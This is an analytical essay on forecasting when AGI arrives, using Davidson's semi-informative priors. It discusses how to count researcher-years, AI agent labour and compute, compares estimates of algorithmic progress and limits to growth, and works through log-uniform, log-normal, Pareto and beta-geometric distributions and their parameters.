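Until recently, humans did all of this labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task such as writing code or monitoring an experiment, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than humans worked. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computation a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

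Adding these agent-workdays to a count of researcher-years has a large effect. Suppose a laboratory's past total is ten times its current annual human labour, and it uses agents at this rate for a full year:

| Value of an agent-workday | Growth in the total | Number of 1% trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 9.6 |
| A tenth of a human workday | 13% | 12.4 |
| A full human workday | 41% | 34.5 |

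The value assigned to agents' work matters so much because agents contributed almost nothing to the past total. A constant error in that value therefore doesn't cancel out the way a constant error in counting humans does, at least until agents have done most of the work. After that, if their use keeps growing quickly, the error shifts forecast dates only a little. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. If agent labour grew that fast, overvaluing it tenfold would shift the dates by just over three months.

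OpenAI's evidence suggests that an agent-workday is worth much less than a human one. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. The agents also spent some of their hours monitoring training runs, which takes a lot of time but perhaps little thought. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks, so increasing agent labour a hundredfold would increase research by less than that.

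The data are hard to compare with other counts because OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and its records miss some use of agents. OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary. Outsiders can check little of this kind of evidence. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

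A forecaster who adds AI agents' hours to researcher-years and their computation to total compute counts the same resource twice. It is cleaner to keep a human headcount as the main series and treat agents as a use of compute, with a separate adjustment for any feedback from AI labour to AI progress.

### Which compute to count

Davidson's measure is the largest training run so far. He relates it to technology with a version of Jones's equation:

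dA/dt = δ · (dC/dt) · A^φ

C is the record so far, and dC/dt, the rate at which the record is rising, replaces the number of researchers. If φ is below 1, each 1% rise in the record improves technology by a fixed percentage, as with researcher-years. Read literally, the equation implies that technology does not improve unless someone breaks the record.

Davidson would have preferred to use all the compute that people have spent on AI research and development, but that is harder to measure and forecast, so he used the largest run as a reasonable proxy. He also tried counting each 1% fall in the price of compute as a trial, but dropped this approach because it did not account for rising budgets.

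His starting level is the compute that $1 would have bought in 1956. By 2020, the price of compute had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude and spending on the largest run had risen from $1 to $4.6 million, so the compute used in the largest run had grown by about 17.7 orders of magnitude. Starting from $10 or $100 instead would have raised his estimates for 2036 by only about 1 or 2 percentage points.

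*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates OpenAI's total research compute from 2018 to 2025 using the company's tax filings and data from Epoch AI. The estimate includes experiments as well as final training runs, but excludes the compute used to serve customers. Converting dollars to FLOP required some guesses about which chips OpenAI used, how busy they were and what they cost. The result is roughly a straight line on a log scale, meaning steady exponential growth.

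Their model gives experiments a role of their own:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute spent on experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. A developer's final training run contributes separately by applying the algorithms to more compute, but does not improve them. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. The model assumes that researchers' labour isn't a bottleneck, which the paper acknowledges is contestable.

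Final training runs are now a minor part of research, so a forecaster who tracks only the largest run leaves out the experiments that made it possible. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that OpenAI used most of its computing capacity in 2024 for experiments, and less for final training runs and serving customers.

For compute, unlike for researchers, it makes little difference whether one counts this year's use or the total so far. If use grows fourfold every year, the compute used in all earlier years combined is only a third of the latest year's.

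The remaining option is effective compute, which multiplies training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If a developer in 2023 could match a 2020 model with a tenth of the compute, then 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would count as 10^26 in 2020 terms. This is closer to what determines a system's abilities, but it has to be measured on the same basis as the distribution over AGI's compute requirements. An estimate of how many FLOP AGI would take with 2020 methods should be compared with effective compute measured from 2020. If the distribution already accounts for better methods, using effective compute counts the improvement twice.

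### How fast compute has grown

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval four to six times), doubling every 5.2 months. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in 2025), used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 1,700 times as much as GPT-3 used, an increase of 3.2 orders of magnitude in five years, or about 4.4 times a year.

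On a log scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in compute. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these gives 5.2-fold a year, close to the growth in compute. However, the figures cover different periods, and price-performance improves in jumps. It was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

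Budgets can change a compute forecast much more than chip prices can. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, already five times the amount in Davidson's conservative projection for 2036.

Other measures of compute have grown more slowly than the largest training run. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimated OpenAI's total compute from the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. He equated these capacities to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. These totals include the compute used to serve ChatGPT's users. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts OpenAI's spending on research compute alone at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, based on uncertain projections in the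 press.

| Measure | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude in five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs, since 2020 | 5× | 3.5 |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023–2025 | 4× | 3.0 |
| World stock of AI chips, by computing power, 2025 | 3× | 2.4 |
| OpenAI's research compute, 2024–2025 | 2.7× | 2.2 |

The last figure is the weakest of the four because it combines the 1.8-fold rise in spending with the 1.49-fold improvement in chips and covers only one year. In any case, the growth rates can't differ for long, because a training run can't use more chips than its developer has, and developers can't use more than the world has made.

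### Where the largest run misleads

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in 2025. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search, but Epoch AI concluded that it very likely used less training compute. If so, GPT-5 would add no trials on Davidson's measure.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict a vast amount of text. In post-training, they refine it, for instance through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions to problems. Until 2024, most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then developers found ways to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques allowed developers to reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that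 needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need only $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute to run the necessary experiments while competitors were pressing it to release something. OpenAI's total research compute probably still rose from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The largest-run measure therefore stalled in a year when OpenAI was putting more resources into research and producing better models.

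GPT-5 was an extreme case, but most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Their compute grew at most 1.6-fold a year, while that of the largest runs grew fivefold a year. Some of the largest runs, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, produced models that weren't clearly better than their competitors. The number of trials recorded would therefore have depended heavily on whether a forecaster used the compute of the best models or of the largest runs.

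Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers were scaling up reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and further growth would require a larger total budget. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but outsiders have little data to check the prediction against. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so developers may have passed Grok 4's record without outsiders knowing.

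The boundaries of a training run are also getting harder to define. Developers can use a large model to write the training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute that trained the larger one. Reinforcement learning requires running the model many times on practice problems, which uses compute in much the same way as serving customers. Once trained, a reasoning model can use more compute on a hard question to get a better answer, but measures of training compute leave out this extra compute. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

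OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 shows that compute for the largest models can fall without a matching fall in total compute. In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks, and restricted its use to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the decline.

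These problems are reasons to measure total research compute rather than the largest training run. The total includes experiments, doesn't depend on how training is divided into stages, and doesn't stop growing when a developer chooses a smaller model. But the public data on it cover few companies and few years. The choice should matter less over a decade or more, since the largest run and the total have to grow at similar rates eventually. Calculating both is worthwhile for a forecast of the next two or three years.

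### How fast algorithms have improved

A forecaster who uses effective compute also needs the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is much less certain than the growth rate of training compute. Several estimates are about threefold a year, but they do not all measure the same thing.

*Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025) notes that Epoch AI's main estimate comes from language models' performance on two standard collections of text. The estimate compares how much training compute successive models needed to predict text equally well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead looks at what users pay to run models that reach a given benchmark score. For frontier models, that price fell five- to tenfold a year. Competition and cheaper hardware explain part of the fall, so the paper isolates open models, which anyone can download and run, and divides out the decline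 in hardware prices.

Whitfill and colleagues work backwards from what AI agents can do. They use METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent completes half the time. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of models, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in size, the time horizon rises roughly as a power of training compute. This gives the effect of compute alone. In their model:

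growth of horizon = effect of compute × (growth of compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

The equation gives the growth of algorithmic efficiency once the effect of compute and the other two growth rates are known. Across the 30 data points, a single slope explains 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks. But the data cover only two families, and the relationship levels off somewhat for the largest models.

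MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives much higher figures. For a given level of ability on an index of benchmarks, it finds the first model to reach that level and the later models that each reached it with less training compute than any before them, then fits a line through them. It repeats this for many levels and averages the slopes with subjective weights to get the headline figure.

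| Estimate | What had to stay the same | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Accuracy in predicting text | about 2.8× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Benchmark score of open models | about 3× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of task that agents complete | about 3.5× |
| MIRI, three middle levels of ability | Score on an index of benchmarks | 16× to 26× |
| MIRI, weighted average | Score on an index of benchmarks | about 60× |

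*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also cites a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithmic progress is about fourfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many benchmarks on one scale to compare models that were never run on the same tests. Its estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

The agreement around threefold is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI measures savings in training, while *The Price of Progress* measures savings in running a finished model. A developer can achieve one without the other, for example by training a smaller model for longer, which saves compute when the model is run but not when it is trained.

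The gap between threefold and sixtyfold is easier to explain, because MIRI's figure measures how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that another model already has. Latecomers can copy published methods, train on the output of larger models without counting the compute that produced it, and concentrate on the skills that the benchmarks test. None of this helps the leading developer in the same way, because no better model exists to learn from.

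The sixtyfold average also depends on a few capability levels with extreme slopes. In a discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, its author prefers the median because it is more robust to outliers. The data leave out proprietary models without good compute estimates, which the author would usually expect to make the result too low. The levels with slopes of 16 to 26 do not include the most questionable models, so catch-up progress well above threefold a year seems real.

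The rate at the frontier is the relevant one for forecasting when AGI first arrives. Training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency at the frontier grows threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Using the catch-up rate instead would give 300-fold growth a year, or 2.5 orders of magnitude. Over five years, the two estimates would differ by 6.5 orders of magnitude, more than any plausible error in the raw compute figures. The catch-up rate is useful for estimating how soon other developers could match the first AGI.

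Progress includes large jumps even if the estimated average rate is correct. The tenfold saving in pre-training compute that came with reasoning models equals about two years of progress at a threefold annual rate. Other improvements may work only at a certain scale or on certain tasks, so compounding today's rate for a decade could overstate the gain.

### Limits to growth

If the cost of the largest run kept rising 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $500 million in 2025, it would reach about $260 billion in 2030 and more than $900 billion in 2031. The money available is growing quickly too. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and Anthropic's from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly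 $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The companies that build the data centres are closer to their financial limits. Epoch AI expects total investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the end of the year. Most of them have borrowed or raised money elsewhere, or are considering it.

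So far, the leading developers have grown faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on they could grow only as fast as the industry. Sustaining fourfold growth would require investment to more than double every year from an already enormous base, which You thinks would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

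Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the compute used for training runs grows fivefold a year, the share of new chips they need doubles each year.

Power and construction limit the size of a single site. A gigawatt-scale data centre, which uses as much electricity as roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. The largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. In posts collected in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI predicted that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. A developer who wants to train with more compute before then must spread training over several sites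 or let it run for longer.

Developers also can't keep extending training runs for much longer. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier models have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but that developers have economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. On current trends, they will reach that limit around 2027 (90% confidence interval: 2025 to 2029). If nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

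According to Epoch AI's trends page, current growth appears set to continue through 2030, which is more optimistic than You's analysis. In the OpenAI projections that Whitfill and colleagues used, the company's compute grows at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A forecaster can treat the first as a fast case and the second as a slow one. If the largest run grew fivefold a year until 2030, and after that only as fast as chips became cheaper, it would gain 3.8 orders of magnitude between 2026 and 2036, compared with 7 if the present trend continued. This slowdown would make later AGI dates considerably more likely.

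The number of researchers has a more distant limit. At 11% a year, the 22,400 people who published on AI in 2019 would become 8 billion in just over 120 years. Davidson expects growth to level off well before then, and his central projections assume 11% until 2036 and 4% afterwards. Total researcher-years would keep rising even if hiring stopped growing, but by shrinking percentages. If the workforce stopped growing when the total was ten times the annual labour, the total would rise by 10% in the next year, 5% ten years later and 2% after forty years. AI agents could replace some of the missing growth, but they need chips and electricity, so the limits on training runs would also limit their numbers.

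## Choosing the distribution over the log input

A forecaster who has measured an input and projected its growth still has to decide how likely each further doubling is to bring AGI. The distributions in use differ mainly in whether that chance rises, stays the same or falls as doublings pass without success. Each pattern reflects a different belief about how hard AGI is.

The table compares four distributions over the training compute needed for AGI. All of them put practically no probability below 10^21 FLOP and a 50% chance below 10^31, so they differ only in shape. The percentages in the first five rows are the chance that the next doubling of compute brings AGI, given that developers have reached the stated level without it.

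| Level reached without AGI | Log-uniform, ceiling at 10^41 | Log-normal, standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude | Pareto | Beta-geometric, one virtual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 1.5% | 0.02% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.0% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 10^31 FLOP | 3.0% | 8.0% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| 10^36 FLOP | 6.0% | 19% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| 10^40 FLOP | 30% | 28% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
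| Initial probability that AGI needs more than 10^41 | 0% | 0.04% | 25% | 33% |

At 10^26 FLOP, a little below the largest known training run, the four chances are within a factor of about two of each other, but they diverge at higher levels. The log-normal figure depends heavily on the assumed spread. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the chance at 10^26 FLOP would be only 0.3%.

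Davidson argues that a different family of distributions would change his results by less than a factor of two if the starting chance, the response to failure and the projected growth stayed the same. With calendar years as trials, an annual chance that never fell would raise the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.2% if it started at 1 in 300, and from 8.9% to 15% if it started at 1 in 100. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive. It also covers only the next few decades, and the distribution's shape matters a great deal for a forecast that runs to 10^36 FLOP.

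### Log-uniform and log-normal

Suppose a log-uniform distribution spans D doublings of the input from its floor to its ceiling. Each doubling starts with a 1/D probability of producing AGI. If the first k doublings don't produce it, the remaining D − k are equally likely to, so the probability for the next one is 1/(D − k). This probability rises with k because the forecaster is certain that the requirement lies below the ceiling, and fewer doublings remain. The distribution suits a forecaster who trusts both bounds and has no opinion about where the requirement lies between them.

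In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the requirement follows a bell curve. Let μ be the centre and σ the standard deviation, both in orders of magnitude, and let z = (log10 x − μ)/σ measure how far the current level x is from the centre. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, the chance that the next doubling succeeds is:

[Φ(z + 0.30/σ) − Φ(z)] / [1 − Φ(z)]

The 0.30 is the size of a doubling in orders of magnitude. Beyond the centre of the curve, each doubling covers less probability, but the probability remaining above it shrinks faster, so each doubling covers a growing share of what remains. A log-normal distribution represents a best guess with a margin of error, and confidence that the guess isn't wildly wrong.

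Davidson rejects a bell curve over the raw amount of time or effort because it would make the forecaster increasingly confident of success as failures accumulated. He thinks nobody should grow more hopeful each year after 500 years of sustained work without AGI. He thinks a log-normal distribution over researcher-years or compute could be reasonable if the forecaster has in mind a ceiling that justifies the thin upper tail, but he did not model one.

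### Pareto

If developers have already used an amount m of the input, a Pareto distribution gives the probability that AGI needs more than x as (m/x)^α. Setting x to 2m gives 2^(−α), so the chance of success before the amount doubles is:

1 − 2^(−α)

The current amount m drops out, so the chance is the same for every doubling. Davidson's report misprints this formula as 1 − α/2. The two agree when α is 1, but when α is 0.5 the correct chance is 29% and the misprinted formula gives 75%.

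In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) give three arguments for a Pareto distribution over time. One extends Laplace's rule to continuous time by assuming that success arrives at a constant but unknown rate λ, with every value of λ equally likely beforehand. For a given λ, the probability of no success by time t is e^(−λt), and integrating this over all λ gives 1/t. Given no success by time T, the probability of still having none by a later time t is therefore T/t, a Pareto distribution with α = 1. For example, after 30 years of failure, the chance of success in the next 30 is 50%.

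By the same formula, one year of failure gives a 50% chance of success in the next year. Davidson finds that unreasonable because people knew before they started that AGI would probably be hard, which is also why he rejects Laplace's rule.

A Pareto distribution over raw researcher-years or compute avoids this problem if α is small, but it requires the forecaster to choose a value for α, which amounts to claiming to know the chance of success per doubling exactly. Failures then don't change the estimate for the next doubling, so someone who began with 2.1% would still believe 2.1% after 60 doublings without success. Davidson's distribution can be understood as a Pareto distribution for a forecaster who doesn't know α and learns about it from failure.

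### The beta-geometric distribution

In Davidson's version, each 1% increase in the input has the same chance p of bringing AGI. Nobody knows p, so he estimates it and revises the estimate.

1. Before any trials, the forecaster describes p with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, which act like α successes and β failures that the forecaster has already seen. (Here α is the number of virtual successes, not the Pareto exponent.)
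2. The average value of p under this distribution is α/(α + β). This is the first-trial probability, which Davidson writes as 1/γ.
3. Each real failure adds one to the count of failures. After n of them, the average is α/(α + β + n).
4. Dividing the top and bottom by α gives the estimated chance that the next trial succeeds:

E(p) = 1 / (γ + n/α)

The true chance p never changes, but the estimate falls because a long run of failures is more likely if p is low. The formula separates two reasons to doubt that the next trial will succeed: γ represents how hard AGI looked at the outset, and n/α represents how much harder it looks after the failures since then.

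With one virtual success, β equals γ − 1 and the probabilities are easy to calculate. The chance that n trials all fail is:

β/(β + 1) × (β + 1)/(β + 2) × … × (β + n − 1)/(β + n) = β/(β + n)

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, so the chance that n trials all fail is β/(β + n). This equals one half when n = β, so a forecaster who gives the first trial a 1 in 300 chance of success expects even odds of success within 299 trials. The probability that trial n is the first to succeed is β/[(β + n − 1)(β + n)], which falls to about a quarter of its starting value by trial β. For other numbers of virtual successes α, with β = α(γ − 1), the chance that n trials all fail is close to [β/(β + n)]^α when β is large.

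A doubling contains about 70 trials, so with one virtual success, the chance that the next doubling succeeds is 70/(β + n + 70). This chance falls as n grows, but at a slowing rate.

After enough failures, n/α becomes much larger than γ and the estimate is approximately α/n. The starting belief no longer matters, and the distribution over the number of trials behaves like a Pareto distribution. Its long tail is in years when the trials are calendar years, but in the logarithm of the input when they are 1% increases, which makes the tail far longer. In the opening table, the beta-geometric distribution gives a 25% chance that AGI needs more than 10^51 FLOP and a 20% chance that it needs more than 10^61, compared with 12.5% and about 6% for the table's Pareto distribution.

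Davidson calculated that, under this distribution, if the number of AI researchers grew at 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stayed constant, there would be a 41% chance that AGI took more than 1.2 million researcher-years. With a constant workforce, each further 1% increase in total researcher-years takes longer than the last, so trials become extremely rare. He regards the long tail as an advantage because it allows for AGI being far harder than anyone expects. In practice, someone who uses this distribution assigns a large probability to AGI never arriving, even before reserving a separate share for the possibility that it is impossible.

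### Choosing the number of virtual successes

The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson chose it partly by asking which updates seemed reasonable. The table starts with a 1 in 100 chance of success per year:

| Virtual successes (α) | Estimate after 50 failures | Estimate after 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1,100 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
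| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

He considers the reduction with 0.1 virtual successes much too large. Fifty failures are not surprising when each year has a 1% chance of success, so they shouldn't cut the estimate to a sixth. An update that big would make sense if people knew that AGI was almost certainly either very easy or very hard. The reduction with 10 virtual successes seems too small to him, because 100 straight failures would happen only about 37% of the time if the true chance were 1%. Such a small change would suit a project that closely resembled many earlier projects of well-known difficulty.

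Davidson prefers a value between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1. He considers the size of the updates and also gives some weight to the shape of the initial beta distribution. He thinks p is more likely to lie between 0 and 1/10,000 than between 1/10,000 and 2/10,000, which requires a value of at most 1. The simple formula for the median is another small reason to use exactly 1.

With fewer virtual successes, the estimated chance of AGI per trial falls faster at first as trials fail, but the forecast has a longer tail. If each year is a trial and the first-trial probability is 1 in 300, the chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years is 3% with one virtual success and 12% with half a virtual success.

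The number of virtual successes matters more on a log scale because a growing field has gone through many more trials relative to γ. With calendar years and a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, using 0.5 virtual successes instead of 1 lowers the estimate for the next trial in 2020 by 15%. With Davidson's central assumptions for researcher-years, it lowers the estimate by 26%. Some of that difference would disappear in practice, because a forecaster who works backwards from a probability of AGI within a century needs a higher first-trial probability when using fewer virtual successes.

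### Setting the first-trial probability

The first-trial probability affects the forecast more than any other parameter. When it is low, doubling it nearly doubles the resulting probability of AGI. Davidson estimates it first for calendar years, by considering how often comparable projects succeed. With one virtual success, a judgment that a project has a probability q of succeeding within n years translates directly into a value for β:

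β = n(1 − q)/q

A 25% chance within 100 years gives β = 300, or a first-trial probability of about 1 in 300. A 50% chance within 50 years gives about 1 in 50. Davidson used four comparisons:

| Comparison | Evidence or judgment | Implied first-trial probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | Eleven successful projects took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 |
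| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | About ten such efforts exist, but he expects fewer than 0.5 successes in ten years, or on a stricter view 0.25 | Below 1/100, or on the stricter view 1/300 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two have occurred in history, and their likelihood rises with the pace of technological progress | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of a resolution in the next year | About 1/170 |

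Davidson considers the first comparison the most informative and the mathematical conjectures the least, even though the conjectures have the best data of the four. Taken at face value, a median of 75 years would suggest a first-trial probability of 1 in 76. He uses a much lower probability because his list contains only projects that succeeded, and because AGI probably requires an unusual number of separate achievements.

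His preferred range is 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and his single best estimate is about 1 in 300, "perhaps higher". (Epoch AI's guide lists his best guess as 4%, but that is the probability of AGI by 2036 that follows from 1 in 300.) He combined the comparisons by judgment, without a formula, and calls all the arguments fairly weak. He thinks other people could reasonably choose numbers three or more times higher or lower. Reviewers suggested different comparisons, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and teleportation, which would have produced a much lower figure. The later calculations are precise, but their results depend heavily on this choice.

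The record of failure is a reason to avoid high first-trial probabilities. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave a 20% probability to AGI being impossible. The 64 years of failure to 2020 would raise that to 29% if the first-trial probability were 1 in 100, and to 52% if it were 1 in 20. Davidson finds the update to 52% implausibly large and takes it as a strong reason to stay below 1 in 20. The update to 29% is only a weak reason to stay below 1 in 100.

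To use researcher-years, he converts the chance per calendar year into a chance per 1% increase. He chooses it so that a field growing at the American average of 4.3% a year would get the same forecast either way. The conversion takes three steps:

1. A field whose total researcher-years grow at 4.3% a year goes through ln(1.043)/ln(1.01), or about 4.23, trials a year.
2. The chance of no success, β/(β + n), stays the same if β grows in proportion to the number of trials. With years as trials β was 299, so it becomes 299 × 4.23, or about 1,265.
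3. The first-trial probability for a 1% increase is therefore about 1 in 1,266.

The first doubling of total researcher-years then has a chance of 70/(1,265 + 70), or 5.2%. Davidson gives about 6% in his note, slightly more than this arithmetic. After k failed doublings, the chance for the next is roughly 1/(19.2 + k). Growth of 11% a year from 1956 to 2020 amounts to 9.6 doublings, which lowers the chance for the next doubling to 3.5%.

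The conversion requires another judgment, about the typical growth rate. At 8.6% a year, the first-trial probability would fall to about 1 in 2,480 and the chance for the first doubling to 2.7%. The conversion could also count the same information twice. Someone who chose 1 in 300 while already expecting AI to attract researchers unusually fast should not raise the forecast again for that growth. Davidson says he tried to avoid this double counting.

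In one version, he assumes that five doublings of the compute used in the largest training run are equivalent to one doubling of researcher-years. This gives about a 1.1% chance of AGI in the first doubling of compute. He also tries values from one to ten in place of five, which widens the range of results by roughly another factor of ten.

### When to start counting failures

The regime start-time matters little when the first-trial probability is low. If each trial is a calendar year and the first-trial probability is 1 in 300, counting from 1956 gives an estimate of 1 in 364 for 2020, and counting from 2000 gives 1 in 320. Davidson considered 2000 because that is roughly when $1 billion could first buy a machine as powerful as the human brain, whose computing power his colleague Joe Carlsmith estimates at 10^15 FLOP per second.

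Davidson argues that ancient years should count for less than modern ones because they brought far less technological progress. A sceptic might start the count in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since the first societies. Weighted by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years from then until 1956 amount to between 139 and 220 modern years. The estimate becomes 1 in 500 to 1 in 580, which is lower than 1 in 364 but far from negligible. Weighting every year equally would cut it to about 1 in 7,300.

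Starting early is equivalent to starting later with a lower first-trial probability. With one virtual success, a forecaster who starts at 1 in 10 and sees ten failures has the same beliefs as one who starts at 1 in 20 and sees none, and both will update identically on later evidence. A forecaster who is unsure when to start can therefore keep 1956 and lower the first-trial probability a little.

On a log scale, choosing a start-time also means choosing a starting amount of input. That amount must be above zero, because going from zero to any positive amount takes infinitely many doublings. The choice makes a large difference for compute. By 2020, the field had gone through about 59 failed doublings counting from what $1 bought in 1956, but about eight counting from 10^21 FLOP.

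### Floors and ceilings

A late start-time gives the beta-geometric distribution a floor, but it represents ceilings poorly. In Davidson's example, a forecaster is sure that AGI needs at least 10^20 FLOP and 90% confident that it needs no more than 10^40. If each order of magnitude counts as a trial, the chance that all 20 trials fail must be 10%, so β/(β + 20) = 0.1 and β is about 2.2.

That number implies a 31% chance of success in the first order of magnitude, a 57% chance that AGI needs less than 10^23 FLOP, and a 75% chance that it needs less than 10^27. Raising the forecaster's confidence in the ceiling from 90% to 95% increases the chance for the first order of magnitude to 49%. A belief about what happens near 10^40 therefore produces a confident forecast that AGI needs barely more than the minimum, which the forecaster never meant to claim. This happens because the distribution's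 tail is so long that only a very high chance of early success can keep 90% of the probability below the ceiling.

A log-uniform distribution with 10% of the probability set aside above the ceiling avoids this. It assigns 4.5% to each of the 20 orders of magnitude below the ceiling, so the chance that AGI needs less than 10^23 FLOP is only 13.5%. Davidson recommends it for anyone who really has a ceiling in mind.

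But the ceiling then needs justification, since it affects the probability everywhere below it. Moving it from 10^41 to 10^51 FLOP, with the floor at 10^21, cuts the chance for each order of magnitude from 5% to 3.3%. A hard ceiling also makes the chance per doubling strangely high close to it. In the opening table, that chance reaches 30% at 10^40 and would be 100% for the last doubling. Setting aside 20% probability for requirements above the ceiling largely fixes this, because the chance per doubling then rises from 1.2% at 10^21 to only 5% at 10^40.

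### Where the compute ranges come from

Most of the figures that forecasters use as bounds or midpoints for compute come from biology. Davidson uses two midpoints. Carlsmith estimates that matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP per second, and a person lives about 10^9 seconds by the age of 30, so a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP while growing up and learning. Davidson's lifetime hypothesis gives a 50% chance that AGI needs no more than this. His evolutionary hypothesis gives a 50% chance that it needs no more than 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's estimate of the computation performed over the course of evolution.

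Davidson paired the lifetime figure with a start in 1956 and the evolutionary figure with a start at 10^21 FLOP. In both versions, about 60 to 66 doublings separate the start from the midpoint, and the first doubling has about a 1.5% chance of producing AGI. By 2020, the chance for the next doubling had fallen to 0.8% in the lifetime version but only to 1.3% in the evolutionary one. AGI therefore had a better chance of arriving soon under the hypothesis that it needs vastly more compute. Davidson found this somewhat surprising and traced it to the late start, since few doublings had passed without AGI. For near-term forecasts, the starting level can matter more than the biological figure.

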